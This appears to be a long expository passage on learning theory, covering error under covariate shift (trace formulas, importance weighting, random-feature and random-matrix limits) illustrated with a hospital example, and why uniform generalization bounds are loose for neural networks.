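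The training data can also supply some of the missing information about the distribution. Langford and McAllester (2004), in *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds*, replace the unknown true errors in the method of Haussler and colleagues with a histogram of the training errors of all classifiers in the class. They report that their bound is usually much tighter than one based on the size of the class. In the example with $2^{100}$ classifiers, the histogram at n = 1,000 would show one classifier with no training errors and almost certainly no other with a training error rate below 6%. The hospital couldn't test $2^{100}$ classifiers one at a time, so it would need a shortcut to obtain that histogram.

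## Large-sample formulas for error on a shifted target

Universal rates do not determine the constants in a learning curve. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the central limit theorem gives them when n is large, for both the source and a shifted target. The simplest version requires two strong assumptions: covariate shift and a well-specified model. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true relation between input and label.

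### The limiting error of a fixed model

Suppose a model with $p$ parameters $\theta$ gives a probability density $f_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the label. For example, a logistic regression that predicts the probability of pneumonia from ten measurements has eleven parameters. The loss is $-\log f_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is small when the model gives the observed label a high probability. Maximum-likelihood estimation returns the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the source sample.

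The true parameters θ* minimise the risk at both hospitals. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, show that for any given X-ray, the average loss is higher with parameters θ than with θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label distribution and the one that θ gives. This divergence is never negative, so θ* is also best on average over any mix of X-rays. Training on the wrong mix of patients therefore still leads towards θ*, although the estimate may be least accurate for the patients who are common at the target.

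The Fisher information measures how sharply the risk curves upwards around θ*:

$$I_S=\mathbb{E}_S\big[-\nabla^2\log f_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\big],\qquad I_T=\mathbb{E}_T\big[-\nabla^2\log f_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Both are p-by-p matrices, and ∇² stands for second derivatives with respect to the parameters. If the source information is high in some direction, a small error in that direction raises the source loss a lot, so the source data determine the parameters well there.

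The training loss has zero slope at $\hat\theta$. For large n, $\hat\theta$ is close to θ*, and a first-order expansion gives

$$0=\nabla\hat R_S(\hat\theta)\approx\nabla\hat R_S(\theta^*)+\nabla^2\hat R_S(\theta^*)\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*).$$

The first term on the right is an average of n independent quantities with mean zero. In a well-specified model their covariance is exactly $I_S$, so by the central limit theorem the average is roughly normal with covariance $I_S/n$. The matrix of second derivatives approaches $I_S$ by the law of large numbers. Solving for the error gives

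$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\;\to\;N\big(0,\,I_S^{-1}\big).$$

The target risk also has zero slope at θ*, so its excess is approximately quadratic in the error:

$$R_T(\hat\theta)-R_T(\theta^*)\approx\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top I_T\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*).$$

Averaging over the limiting distribution gives an excess target risk of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_TI_S^{-1})}{2n},$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without shift the trace is p and the excess is p/(2n).

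For linear regression with normal noise of variance 1, the Fisher information is the matrix of average products of the inputs. Suppose the source and target hospitals use the same two uncorrelated measurements with mean zero. Both measurements have variance 1 at the target, but the second has variance 0.01 at the source. The trace is then 1 + 100 = 101, compared with 2 if the hospitals were alike, so the source hospital needs about 50 times as many patients to reach the same target error. If the second measurement never varied at the source, $I_S$ would have no inverse and the formula would be undefined. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) gives a bound for such cases that uses the same trace with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts $I_S$ only in the directions that the source data determine. The bound adds terms for a penalty on the parameters and for the distance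 between θ* and the point that the estimate approaches.

### Weighting when the model is right and when it is wrong

Unweighted training minimises an estimate of source risk. Weighting each example by the density ratio w turns this into an estimate of target risk. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that for large n these weights are the best choice if the model is misspecified, while equal weights are best if it is correct.

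We can verify the second result for a model with one coefficient, y = θx plus noise of variance 1. If each example has weight v(x), the limiting variance of $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_S[v^2x^2]}{(\mathbb{E}_S[vx^2])^2}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_S[x^2]}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, with equality when v is constant. All the weighted estimates approach the same θ*, so unequal weights only add variance.

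If the model is wrong, the best parameters depend on the mix of patients. Suppose the label is exactly x², and the hospital fits a line through the origin, y = θx. Readings are spread evenly from 0 to 2 at the source and from 0 to 1 at the target. As n grows, the unweighted slope approaches 1.5, while the best slope for the target is 0.75. The mean squared error on target patients is 0.2 with a slope of 1.5, the same as predicting 0 for every patient, and 0.0125 with a slope of 0.75. The density ratio is 2 for readings below 1 and 0 for readings above 1, so weighting discards the source patients with readings above 1, and the slope approaches 0.75.

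Shimodaira adds that for moderate n the best weights lie between no weighting and full weighting. For example, suppose the linear model is only slightly wrong because the label is x + 0.1x² plus noise of variance 1, with the same readings as before. The unweighted line has an excess squared error on the target of about 0.0019 that does not shrink as n grows, plus a sampling error of about 0.25/n. The weighted line has only sampling error, but this is about 2/n because the line uses only the half of the patients with low readings, which give less information about the slope. Below about 930 patients, the unweighted line does better on average. At 930 patients both lines have an excess of about 0.0021, but giving patients with high readings a tenth of the weight of the others cuts it to about 0.0012.

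The hospital can't compute these figures because they depend on the true curve. Shimodaira therefore chooses the weights by minimising a variant of the information criterion, which estimates the expected loss from the data.

### The same trace at finite n

Limit theorems don't state how large n must be. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that above a threshold n, with probability at least 1−2δ, the excess target risk of the unweighted estimate is at most

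$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_TI_S^{-1})\,\log(p/\delta)}{n}.$$

The constant c is the same for all problems, but the theorem doesn't give its value. The threshold grows polynomially with p and with quantities that describe how smooth the loss is and how well the source data determine the parameters. The density ratio doesn't appear and may be unbounded.

They also prove a lower bound. For any method, and for n above another threshold, some true parameters near a given reference point make the average excess at least $\mathrm{Tr}(I_TI_S^{-1})/(50n)$. The bound uses the actual source and target inputs and takes the worst case only over the true parameters. It holds even for methods that know the target's input distribution exactly, so unlabelled target X-rays, which the hospital would need to estimate w, can't improve the worst case over these parameters by more than a constant factor and a logarithm.

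Ge and colleagues contrast their $1/n$ rate with the $1/\sqrt n$ rate of the importance-weighting bounds for a shifted target. Their rate is faster because the excess risk is quadratic in the parameter errors near the minimum, and those errors are of order $1/\sqrt n$. Uniform bounds instead control the gap between training error and risk, which is usually of order $1/\sqrt n$ even for one fixed model.

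The result assumes that the model is well-specified. Ge and colleagues argue that this assumption is becoming more realistic because modern models are large enough to represent almost any relation. But the result also requires I_S to be invertible and the training loss to have a single minimum. Large neural networks usually violate both conditions, since reordering the hidden units changes the parameters without changing the predictions. The threshold for n also rises with p.

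Unweighted training can lose its advantage in classes with infinitely many parameters, even when the class contains the true model. Ge and colleagues cite a proof by Cong Ma and colleagues that unweighted training is suboptimal for some classes of smooth functions, where knowing the function in one region doesn't determine it in another.

### A regression example with an exact answer

Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay from p = 100 measurements. The label is a linear function of the measurements plus normal noise of variance 1. At the source the measurements are independent standard normal variables, and at the target each has twice the variance. Maximum likelihood is then ordinary least squares. If X is the n-by-100 matrix of source measurements and ε the vector of noise,

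$$\hat\theta-\theta^*=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2=\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X^\top X)^{-1}\big]=\frac{100}{n-101}.$$

The last step is a standard result about normal variables and requires n > 101. On the target, the excess squared error is twice the squared length of the parameter error, so its exact average is 200/(n−101). Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give the general formula, which is Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(n−p−1) for noise of variance 1.

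The formula for a fixed model gives 200/n, with no factor of one half here because the log loss is half the squared error plus a constant. The proportional limit, in which p and n grow together at a fixed ratio, gives 200/(n−100).

| n | Exact average excess | Fixed-model limit | Proportional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.08 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.2225 | 0.2000 | 0.2222 |
| 10,000 | 0.02020 | 0.02000 | 0.02020 |

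With 150 patients, the fixed-model limit is too low by a factor of three, while the proportional limit is only 2% too low. With 10,000 patients, the difference between the two limits hardly matters. However, the proportional limit is a poor approximation when n is barely larger than p. At n = 102, the exact average is 200, but the proportional limit gives 100.

These are averages over training sets, but a hospital has only one training set. At n = 1,000, the excess varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about 15% of its mean.

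Bounds based on importance weighting give nothing here. For a single measurement, the density ratio is $w(x)=e^{x^2/4}/\sqrt2$, which has no maximum. Its second moment at the source is

$$\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=\int\frac12\,e^{x^2/2}\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx=\int\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx=\infty.$$

With 100 independent measurements, the second moment is also infinite, so a bound that uses it is vacuous for every sample size n. However, the actual excess with 10,000 patients is 0.02.

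With a smaller shift, the second moment is finite but still very large. If the target variance is 1.5, the second moment for 100 measurements is about 1.8 million, while the exact excess is only 150/(n−101). In large samples, weighted least squares would then need about 2.4 million times as many patients as ordinary least squares to reach the same target error. Weighting protects against error when the relation bends at extreme readings, where the source has few patients. This protection is unnecessary if the linear model is correct, because the coefficients it learns from ordinary readings also apply to extreme ones.

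The constants in the theorem of Ge and colleagues are also far from exact in this example. The threshold for n is 400 log(100/δ) times an unspecified constant. For a 95% guarantee (δ = 0.025), the threshold is about 3,300 if that constant is 1. If c is also 1, the upper bound on the squared error is about 3,300/n, compared with an actual average of about 200/n. The lower bound is 8/n.

The threshold also depends on the kind of shift. If the target measurements keep a variance of 1 but each mean moves from 0 to 1, the trace is again 200, so the exact average excess is still 200/(n−101). But the threshold, ignoring the logarithm and the unspecified constant, rises from 400 to about 265,000. At least for the average error, this increase is an artifact of the proof.

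A shift can also raise the error when it has nothing to do with the label. In a logistic regression example, Ge and colleagues move the target inputs by a distance r in a direction that doesn't affect the label. The trace is of the order of p + r². The r² term appears because the hospital doesn't know that the direction is irrelevant, and its estimated coefficient for that direction is never exactly zero. A brighter scanner could raise the error in this way, even if brightness has no relation to disease.

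### Letting the parameters grow with the data

The fixed-model limit fails at n = 150 because it treats the sample covariance of the inputs as equal to the true covariance. In the regression example, the true variance of the source inputs is 1 in every direction, but with 150 patients and 100 measurements, the sample variances along the sample's principal directions range from about 0.03 to 3.3. Least squares divides by these variances, so the directions with the smallest sample variances contribute the most error. The average reciprocal of the sample variances is close to 3, which explains the factor of three in the table.

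When p stays fixed and n grows, all these sample variances approach 1. When p/n stays at two thirds, they remain spread out however large n becomes, but their distribution settles to a known shape. Random matrix theory supplies that shape. The proportional limit of the excess is then

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{t}{s}\Big],\qquad \phi=\frac pn<1,$$

where σ² is the noise variance, and s and t are the source and target variances along the same direction. The average runs over the principal directions of the source inputs. In the example, t/s is 2 everywhere, which gives 200/(n−100).

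Tripuraneni and colleagues extend this to a neural network with k inputs and one hidden layer of p units. The weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the p output weights, minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The inputs are normal with mean zero, and the labels are a linear function of them plus noise. As n, k and p grow at fixed ratios, the target error (excluding noise in the target labels) approaches a value that we can calculate by solving one equation numerically. The formula holds for p below, equal to or above n, except that without a penalty the error becomes infinite at p = n.

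The full formula is long, but it becomes simple when p is much larger than n, the penalty has its best value, and the inputs have the same total variance at both hospitals. With φ now equal to k/n, the target error is

$$\phi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{t}{\phi+as}\Big],\qquad\text{where }a>0\text{ solves}\quad\frac1a=\sigma^2+\phi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{s}{\phi+as}\Big].$$

Suppose there are twice as many patients as inputs, and the noise variance is 0.1. The source inputs have variance 1.5 in half of the directions and 0.5 in the other half, and the part of the label that the inputs explain has an average variance of 1. Solving the equation gives a = 5.53. Each unit of target variance then contributes 0.057 to the error in a direction with high source variance and 0.153 in a direction with low source variance, where the source data determine the relation less well. Averaged over the directions,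 the error without shift is 0.081. It rises to 0.129 if the two variances swap places at the target, and falls to 0.062 if the target variance is 1.9 in the directions with high source variance and 0.1 in the others.

### Which shifts hurt

The example follows a general rule from Tripuraneni and colleagues. They call a shift hard if t/s never increases as s increases and the target's total variance is at least as large as the source's. A hard shift therefore moves target variance towards directions where source patients differ little. When total variance is equal, a hard shift never reduces the bias, the part of the error that remains after averaging over training sets and random weights.

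It never reduces the total error either, as long as the label noise is below a limit that depends on the hidden units. For ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and inputs with an average variance of 1, this limit is a noise variance of about 0.36. With more noise the rule can fail, although choosing the best penalty for the target restores it in the cases examined.

The rule leaves many shifts unclassified. If a shift raises the target variance only in directions with intermediate source variance, t/s rises and then falls. Tripuraneni and colleagues construct shifts of this kind whose ranking by error changes with the number or type of hidden units. So even in this simple network, the distance between the two input distributions can't determine how much a shift increases the error, and the calculation sometimes has to include the model.

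### More parameters and a straight line

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that adding hidden units never increases the bias when inputs have equal total variance at both hospitals. Without a penalty, the variance becomes infinite at p = n, where the network can only just fit every training label, and then falls as p grows. Beyond p = n, a larger network also narrows the difference between target and source error for a hard shift.

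The formulas give the following errors for the example in which the two variances swap places, with ReLU units and no penalty.

| Hidden units per patient, p/n | Source error | Target error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.423 | 0.550 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.085 |
| Unlimited | 0.111 | 0.183 | 0.072 |

Adding units reduces error at both hospitals, but the difference in error between them never disappears, because the extra units add no information about the directions in which source patients differ little.

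The three pairs of errors lie exactly on a straight line:

$$\text{target error}=0.052+1.18\times\text{source error}.$$

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, in their setting with p > n and no penalty, the target error is always linear in the source error as p varies. This is because p affects both errors only through the ratio n/(p−n). Here the source error is 0.111 + 0.312 n/(p−n) and the target error is 0.183 + 0.367 n/(p−n). If the total variances are equal, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. For the easier target with variances of 1.9 and 0.1, the slope is 0.93.

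This linear relation resembles the straight lines that other researchers had found when they tested image classifiers on shifted data, and Tripuraneni and colleagues offer it as an explanation. It explains those results only partially, because the theorem covers squared error in networks that differ only in width, while the earlier tests compared the accuracy of classifiers that differ in many other ways. In calculations by Tripuraneni and colleagues, a small penalty bends the line only slightly, but the relation is far from linear when p is below n.

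A hospital without target labels also has to choose the penalty using only source patients. For a hard shift and p below n, the best penalty for the target can be much larger than the best one for the source. The two get closer as p grows. In the limit of infinite p, they are equal if the source and target have the same total variance, so tuning on source patients then also gives the best penalty for the target.

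### What the formulas assume

All these formulas concern covariate shift, but they differ in their other assumptions.

| Result | Relation between input and label | Inputs | Accuracy at an actual n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace formula for fixed p | In the model class | Source data determine every parameter | Approximate, with no stated error |
| Bound of Ge and colleagues | In the model class, with a smooth loss and a single minimum | Source data determine every parameter | Valid above a threshold, with an unspecified constant |
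| 200/(n−101) and its general form | Linear, with constant noise | Normal at the source | Exact average for n > p+1 |
| Random-feature formula of Tripuraneni and colleagues | Linear, with random coefficients and constant noise | Normal at both hospitals | Approximate, with no stated error |

The assumption of a linear relation in the last row is less restrictive than it looks, because when k grows in proportion to n, the network can learn only the linear part of the relation. This also limits how well the formula describes real networks, which can learn nonlinear patterns from X-rays.

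The coefficients in that row are also random, with no preferred direction, so the label is as likely to depend on a direction in which source patients vary a lot as on one in which they hardly vary. A disease that mostly affects one region of the lung would not fit this description. Finally, the first layer is never trained, whereas the features of a trained network depend on the source data.

The formulas don't use target labels, but they do require the target variances t. A hospital could estimate these from unlabelled target X-rays, although when k is comparable to the number of X-rays, the estimates have the same kind of error as the sample variances in the regression example.

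### Exact results from 2025 and 2026

Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026) relax some of these assumptions in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*. They consider several source hospitals whose patients have different average measurements but the same linear relation between measurements and label. The hospitals can pool their data and train one model, or each train a model and average the predictions. Using the proportional limit, they show that the pooled model always has the lower target error if the true coefficients are random and every model has its best penalty.

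The exception they find occurs when the models are fitted without a penalty. Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each and the model has 200 parameters. The pooled model has exactly as many patients as parameters, so its error becomes very large. Each hospital's own model has twice as many parameters as patients, which keeps its error moderate, and averaging the two models does better than pooling the data. When the true coefficients are fixed, the best way to average depends on how those coefficients align with the differences between hospitals, and Ramchandran and Mukherjee identify no method that is best in general.

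*Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) looks for the best possible method instead of analysing the error of a given one. It proves a minimax result for linear regression in high dimensions, meaning that it finds the lowest error a method can guarantee in the worst case. According to the paper, earlier optimality results were either asymptotic, like Shimodaira's, or used a coarse description of the shift, like the transfer exponent.

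The relation between input and label can also change. In the regression example, suppose the target's true coefficients differ from the source's by a vector of squared length 0.1. The average excess on the target becomes

$$0.2+\frac{200}{n-101}.$$

With 10,000 patients it is 0.22, nearly all of it from the changed relation.

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, studies this kind of change in financial forecasting, where predictors rarely explain more than 5% of the variation in returns and their relation to returns drifts over time. The model is again a network with random features and a penalty. For a given penalty, it does better than always predicting zero only if the signal-to-noise ratio is above a threshold, and drift raises that threshold. A larger penalty can protect against a weaker signal, so Laguerre uses the formula to choose a minimum penalty before forecasting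 begins.

Laguerre also finds that more parameters make things worse when the signal is weaker in the new data than in the training data, in that the distortion of the model's error relative to zero grows with the number of random features. Tripuraneni and colleagues, by contrast, find that more features make the model more robust under covariate shift. The two results are compatible because a larger network can use the true relation more fully, which is a disadvantage when the relation no longer holds. But a hospital that doesn't know which kind of shift it faces can't tell from these theorems whether to use a larger network.

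*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a shift in the labels but not the inputs. A wide "student" network is trained on the predictions of a narrower "teacher" and tested against the true labels. On a scale where predicting zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's is at least 0.0001. For some simple relations between inputs and labels, stopping training at the right time brings the student's error down to the order of the teacher's error squared, because the student learns the true pattern before it learns most of the teacher's mistakes. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher. The formulas assume unlimited training data, so they describe only the effect of the wrong labels.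 For ReLU networks, they also rely on an unproved assumption that the features behave like normal variables.

Exact formulas exist for more realistic features, but only without shift. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) covers any fixed features with a trained linear output, including the intermediate layers of a pretrained network. The features need not be random or independent, as long as smooth functions of them stay close to their averages. Extending these formulas to a shifted target would bring the theory closer to hospital practice, since many hospitals would start from a network that someone else had trained.

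Other work bounds the error of the formulas themselves. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* does this without shift: *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) gives explicit errors at finite n for several ways of regularising a linear model, including stopping gradient descent early. Laguerre gives one for random features without drift. The difference between formula and truth, relative to the model's predicted error, is at most an unspecified constant times a sum of two terms, one of which contains the factor

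$$\frac{(\log n)^{7/2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

At n = 10,000 this factor is about 24, and it doesn't fall below 1 until n is about two billion. If the constant and the remaining factors are around 1, the guarantee is vacuous for any hospital. The formulas seem to be far more accurate than the guarantee implies, since Tripuraneni and colleagues found that they closely matched simulations of networks with only 512 inputs.

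## Tests and theorems on how loose the bounds are without shift

For ten measurements and 10,000 patients, the VC bound allows a gap of 20 percentage points between training error and risk, but the actual gap in the coin-toss example was 1.3 points. Again assuming no shift, we now ask which steps of the proof cause such differences and whether a better proof could remove them.

### Five sources of slack

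Bottou lists five places where a VC bound can lose accuracy:

1. The bound covers the worst distribution, and the actual one may be easier.
2. It covers every classifier in the class, including many that no sensible training method would return.
3. Symmetrisation, which replaces the risk with the error on a second sample, is a conservative inequality.
4. The VC dimension gives only an upper limit on the number of label patterns.
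5. The union bound adds up the classifiers' chances of failure even if they tend to fail together.

To see how much of the looseness comes from the union bound, Bottou removed most of the other sources. As in the covering argument, the bound is on the difference between training and test error over random splits of one fixed dataset. The risk never appears, so the bound doesn't need symmetrisation. It counts only the classifiers that training returns on some split, instead of the whole class. The result applies only to this dataset, and extending it to new patients requires a further assumption, such as independent draws.

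The dataset was 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and the classifier was a network with 60,000 parameters. Bottou trained it on 1,000 random splits, always from the same starting weights. The median error was 7.5% on the 500 training digits and 14% on the 500 test digits.

Let K be the number of different patterns of right and wrong answers that the classifiers produce on the 1,000 digits, and ν a classifier's error rate on all of them. The bound on the median gap is then approximately

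$$2\sqrt{\frac{\nu(1-\nu)\log(4K)}{500}}.$$

A network of this size can presumably produce any pattern, so K is $2^{1000}$ for the whole class. The bound on the median test error is then 125%, which is vacuous. K would have to be 62 for the bound to match the observed errors. But the bound depends on K only through its logarithm, so even a K of 100 million would give a bound of about 22%.

Bottou could not determine K for the classifiers that training returns. All 18,000 splits produced different patterns. By the birthday problem, this implies with over 80% confidence that K is greater than 100 million, but it sets no upper limit on K, so the 22% is not a guarantee.

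The patterns differed, but not by much. In a typical pair of trained networks, one was right and the other wrong on about 75 digits, compared with about 180 if their errors had been independent. Most digits were always right or always wrong, whichever half the network had trained on. The networks therefore tend to get the same digits wrong, which is when the union bound is loose.

Covering exploits this overlap. Among the patterns from 10,000 splits, one was within 120 digits of all the others, and 3,317 were enough for every other pattern to be within 50 digits of at least one of them. The resulting bounds on the median test error were within a factor of two of the observed 14%. With the 3,317 representatives, for example, the formula gives about 28%, including 10 points to allow for the distance of 50 digits.

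So most of the looseness in this experiment came from counting patterns that training never produces. This suggests proving a bound for a smaller class that contains what training returns and little else.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Many researchers tried this for neural networks by limiting the size of the weights instead of the number of parameters. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how two such bounds change with n. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training when, on 99% of the training examples, the score for the correct digit was at least 10 higher than the score for any other digit.

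The test error fell roughly like $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the error by 63% and makes the bound almost five times as large. The bounds grew despite having $\sqrt n$ in the denominator because the numerator contains the distance the weights move during training, which grew at least like $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input), which grew about in proportion to $n$.

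The growth depends on how the network is trained, and the bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch of examples. Still, an older bound based on the number of parameters at least shrinks as n grows, so replacing that number with norms introduced a new problem.

### A classifier that two-sided bounds can't explain

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some settings replacing these norms with any other measure of size cannot solve the problem, even if the class contains only the classifiers that gradient descent returns and all of them have a tiny risk.

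In a medical version of their construction, each X-ray has a few informative pixels $x_1$ and a large number D of noise pixels $x_2$, and the label y is +1 or −1. The informative part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise is normal with variance 32/D in each pixel, so its total squared length is about 32. The classifier is linear, and training takes a single gradient step from zero. The weights are then

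$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The informative pixels push every X-ray's score towards the correct label by $2nu\cdot 2u=4$. The noise pixels' contribution depends on whether the classifier has seen that noise before. If D is 1,024 times n, the contributions are as follows.

| X-ray | From informative pixels | From noise pixels | Total towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
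| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| From the training set | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| From the training set, with the sign of its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies only about 0.003% of new X-rays. But if we reverse the noise in every training X-ray, it misclassifies all of them.

The reversed sample is just as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound with confidence 1−δ may fail on a set of samples with total probability δ, but this set must be the same for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all samples lie outside this set, along with their reversals. The bound must therefore hold on a sample where some classifier has 100% error despite a risk near zero. This means the bound can't be much below 100 percentage points, although the real gap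 is 0.003.

In this pairing the error on the sample is far above the risk, whereas the concern in a hospital is a risk far above the sample error. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their theorem applies only to two-sided bounds. A one-sided bound for the same classifiers would be tiny, since their risks are all tiny. But the usual proofs control both directions with the same quantity. Rademacher complexity, for instance, gives each example a random sign, so it is equally large for both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, are nearly vacuous here as well.

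Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. The network had 100,000 hidden ReLU units and was trained on between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell like $1/\sqrt n$. They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label. The moved points have the same distribution as a fresh sample, but the network misclassified them all. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on the whole but has small distortions around the training points.

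That remains a conjecture. Leroux and colleagues describe the result as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning, but the theorem covers only particular constructed problems. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence would work if training penalised large weights.

### Surrogates and perfect fits

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if we apply it to a different classifier. For any surrogate g, the gap of the trained classifier h splits into

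$$R_S(h)-\hat R_S(h)=\big[R_S(h)-R_S(g)\big]+\big[R_S(g)-\hat R_S(g)\big]+\big[\hat R_S(g)-\hat R_S(h)\big].$$

The surrogate should resemble h but come from a class where uniform convergence holds, so that the second term is small. In the X-ray construction, the surrogate g could be h without its noise weights. This surrogate never makes an error, so the second and third terms are zero. The first term is 0.003%, which follows directly from the normal distribution.

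Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this smaller classifier. They objected that a bound on its error doesn't explain why the original works, and that no uniform bound could extend to the original. Negrea and colleagues agree that something other than uniform convergence must account for the difference between the two classifiers. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how much of the explanation uniform convergence should provide.

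Their main example is linear regression with more parameters than data points, where many coefficient vectors fit the noisy labels exactly and the method returns the shortest. Under conditions that Peter Bartlett and colleagues called benign, the risk of this solution approaches the lowest possible risk as the sample size n grows. Yet for any fixed class that contains the solution with probability above 2/3, the largest gap in the class exceeds 1.5 times the lowest possible risk at arbitrarily large n. Negrea and colleagues' surrogate is the solution the method would have returned if the labels had no noise. Its average loss on the noisy training labels is the noise variance, so the third term adds an amount no predictor can avoid.

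They first claimed a result under slightly weaker conditions than Bartlett's, but a technical lemma was missing a hypothesis. The corrected version essentially reproduces Bartlett's bound under his conditions. It shows that uniform convergence can be used in such a proof, but not that using it gives a better result.

Another reply restricts the class to models that fit the given sample perfectly. In a linear regression problem, *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) proves that bounds based on the norm alone can't show any learning, and that no ordinary uniform bound can show that the risk approaches its minimum. But a uniform bound over only the low-norm predictors with zero training error does show that the risk approaches its minimum. The restriction would also exclude the troublesome pairs in the X-ray construction, because the classifier trained on the original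 sample doesn't fit the reversed one.

Leroux and colleagues survey newer bounds in which the class depends on the sample in another way, because it contains only the models that training passes through on that sample. These bounds must include a penalty for the dependence. Nobody can compute the original penalty for practical training methods, so recent work instead assumes that changing a few examples would change the training path only slightly. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, use no class and follow the network's outputs during training. They prove that if training makes no progress on some component of the training error, that component has no effect on test predictions, so label noise that stays in it is harmless.

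### Bound and error computed exactly

None of these results measures how large the gap between bound and truth is in a typical case. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculate it in the proportional limit for a network with fixed random weights in its hidden layer. The loss is squared error, and the true relation is linear, with or without noise in the labels. They compare three quantities:

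- the largest difference between risk and training error among all networks whose output weights are not much larger than a perfect fit requires,
- the largest risk among those of these networks that fit the training data perfectly,
- the actual risk of the smallest perfect fit.

These are the exact limits of the three quantities, with no union bound or loose constant, so the differences between them come entirely from covering a whole class instead of one model. When the networks are very wide and there are many more examples than inputs, ten times as much data changes the limits as follows.

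| | Ordinary uniform bound | Uniform bound over perfect fits | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label noise | Falls by a factor of 3.2 | Falls by a factor of 10 | Falls by a factor of 100 |
| Label noise, excess over the noise variance | Grows by a factor of 3.2 | Stays about the same | Falls by a factor of 10 |

Without noise, both bounds go to zero, but too slowly. With noise, the ordinary bound gets worse as the sample grows, much as in the experiments of Nagarajan and Kolter. The squared length of the weights needed to fit $n$ noisy labels grows in proportion to $n$. The largest gap behaves like that squared length divided by $\sqrt n$, so it grows like $\sqrt n$. Restricting the class to perfect fits keeps the bound finite but, unlike in the linear problem, doesn't show that the excess risk vanishes.

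The bounds describe the effect of network size better. As the number of hidden units grows, all three quantities approach their limits at the same rate, so a hospital that used either bound to choose a width would correctly pick a wide network.

Yang and colleagues got these rates from numerical values of their formulas instead of deriving them. Their formulas also depend on two technical assumptions about random matrices, which they believe hold but did not prove. They see exact limits as a way to measure how tight a finite-sample bound is.

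### Bounds that can't be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no formula using only the class, the training set and the trained model can be accurate for every network and dataset, even if it doesn't rely on uniform convergence. The proof assumes an overparameterised setting, meaning that there are too few examples for any method to learn every distribution under consideration. A class of VC dimension d meets this condition whenever there are at most d/2 examples.

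Suppose a hospital sees 20,000 different X-rays equally often, a fair coin decided the correct label for each, and the class contains every possible labelling of them. The training set has 10,000 examples. One training method ignores the data and always returns the same classifier, which happens to be correct, so its risk is 0. Another picks at random from the classifiers that fit the training set. At least 10,000 X-rays are missing from the training set, and this method guesses their labels correctly half the time, so its risk is at least about 25%.

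In both cases, the formula's inputs are a sample and a classifier that fits it perfectly. Given the sample, the correct classifier is equally likely to be any of those that fit, so nothing distinguishes the two methods' results. Any estimate of the risk must therefore be wrong by at least 12.5 points in one of the cases. An upper bound that is valid for the second method must be at least about 25%, so it is loose by 25 points for the first.

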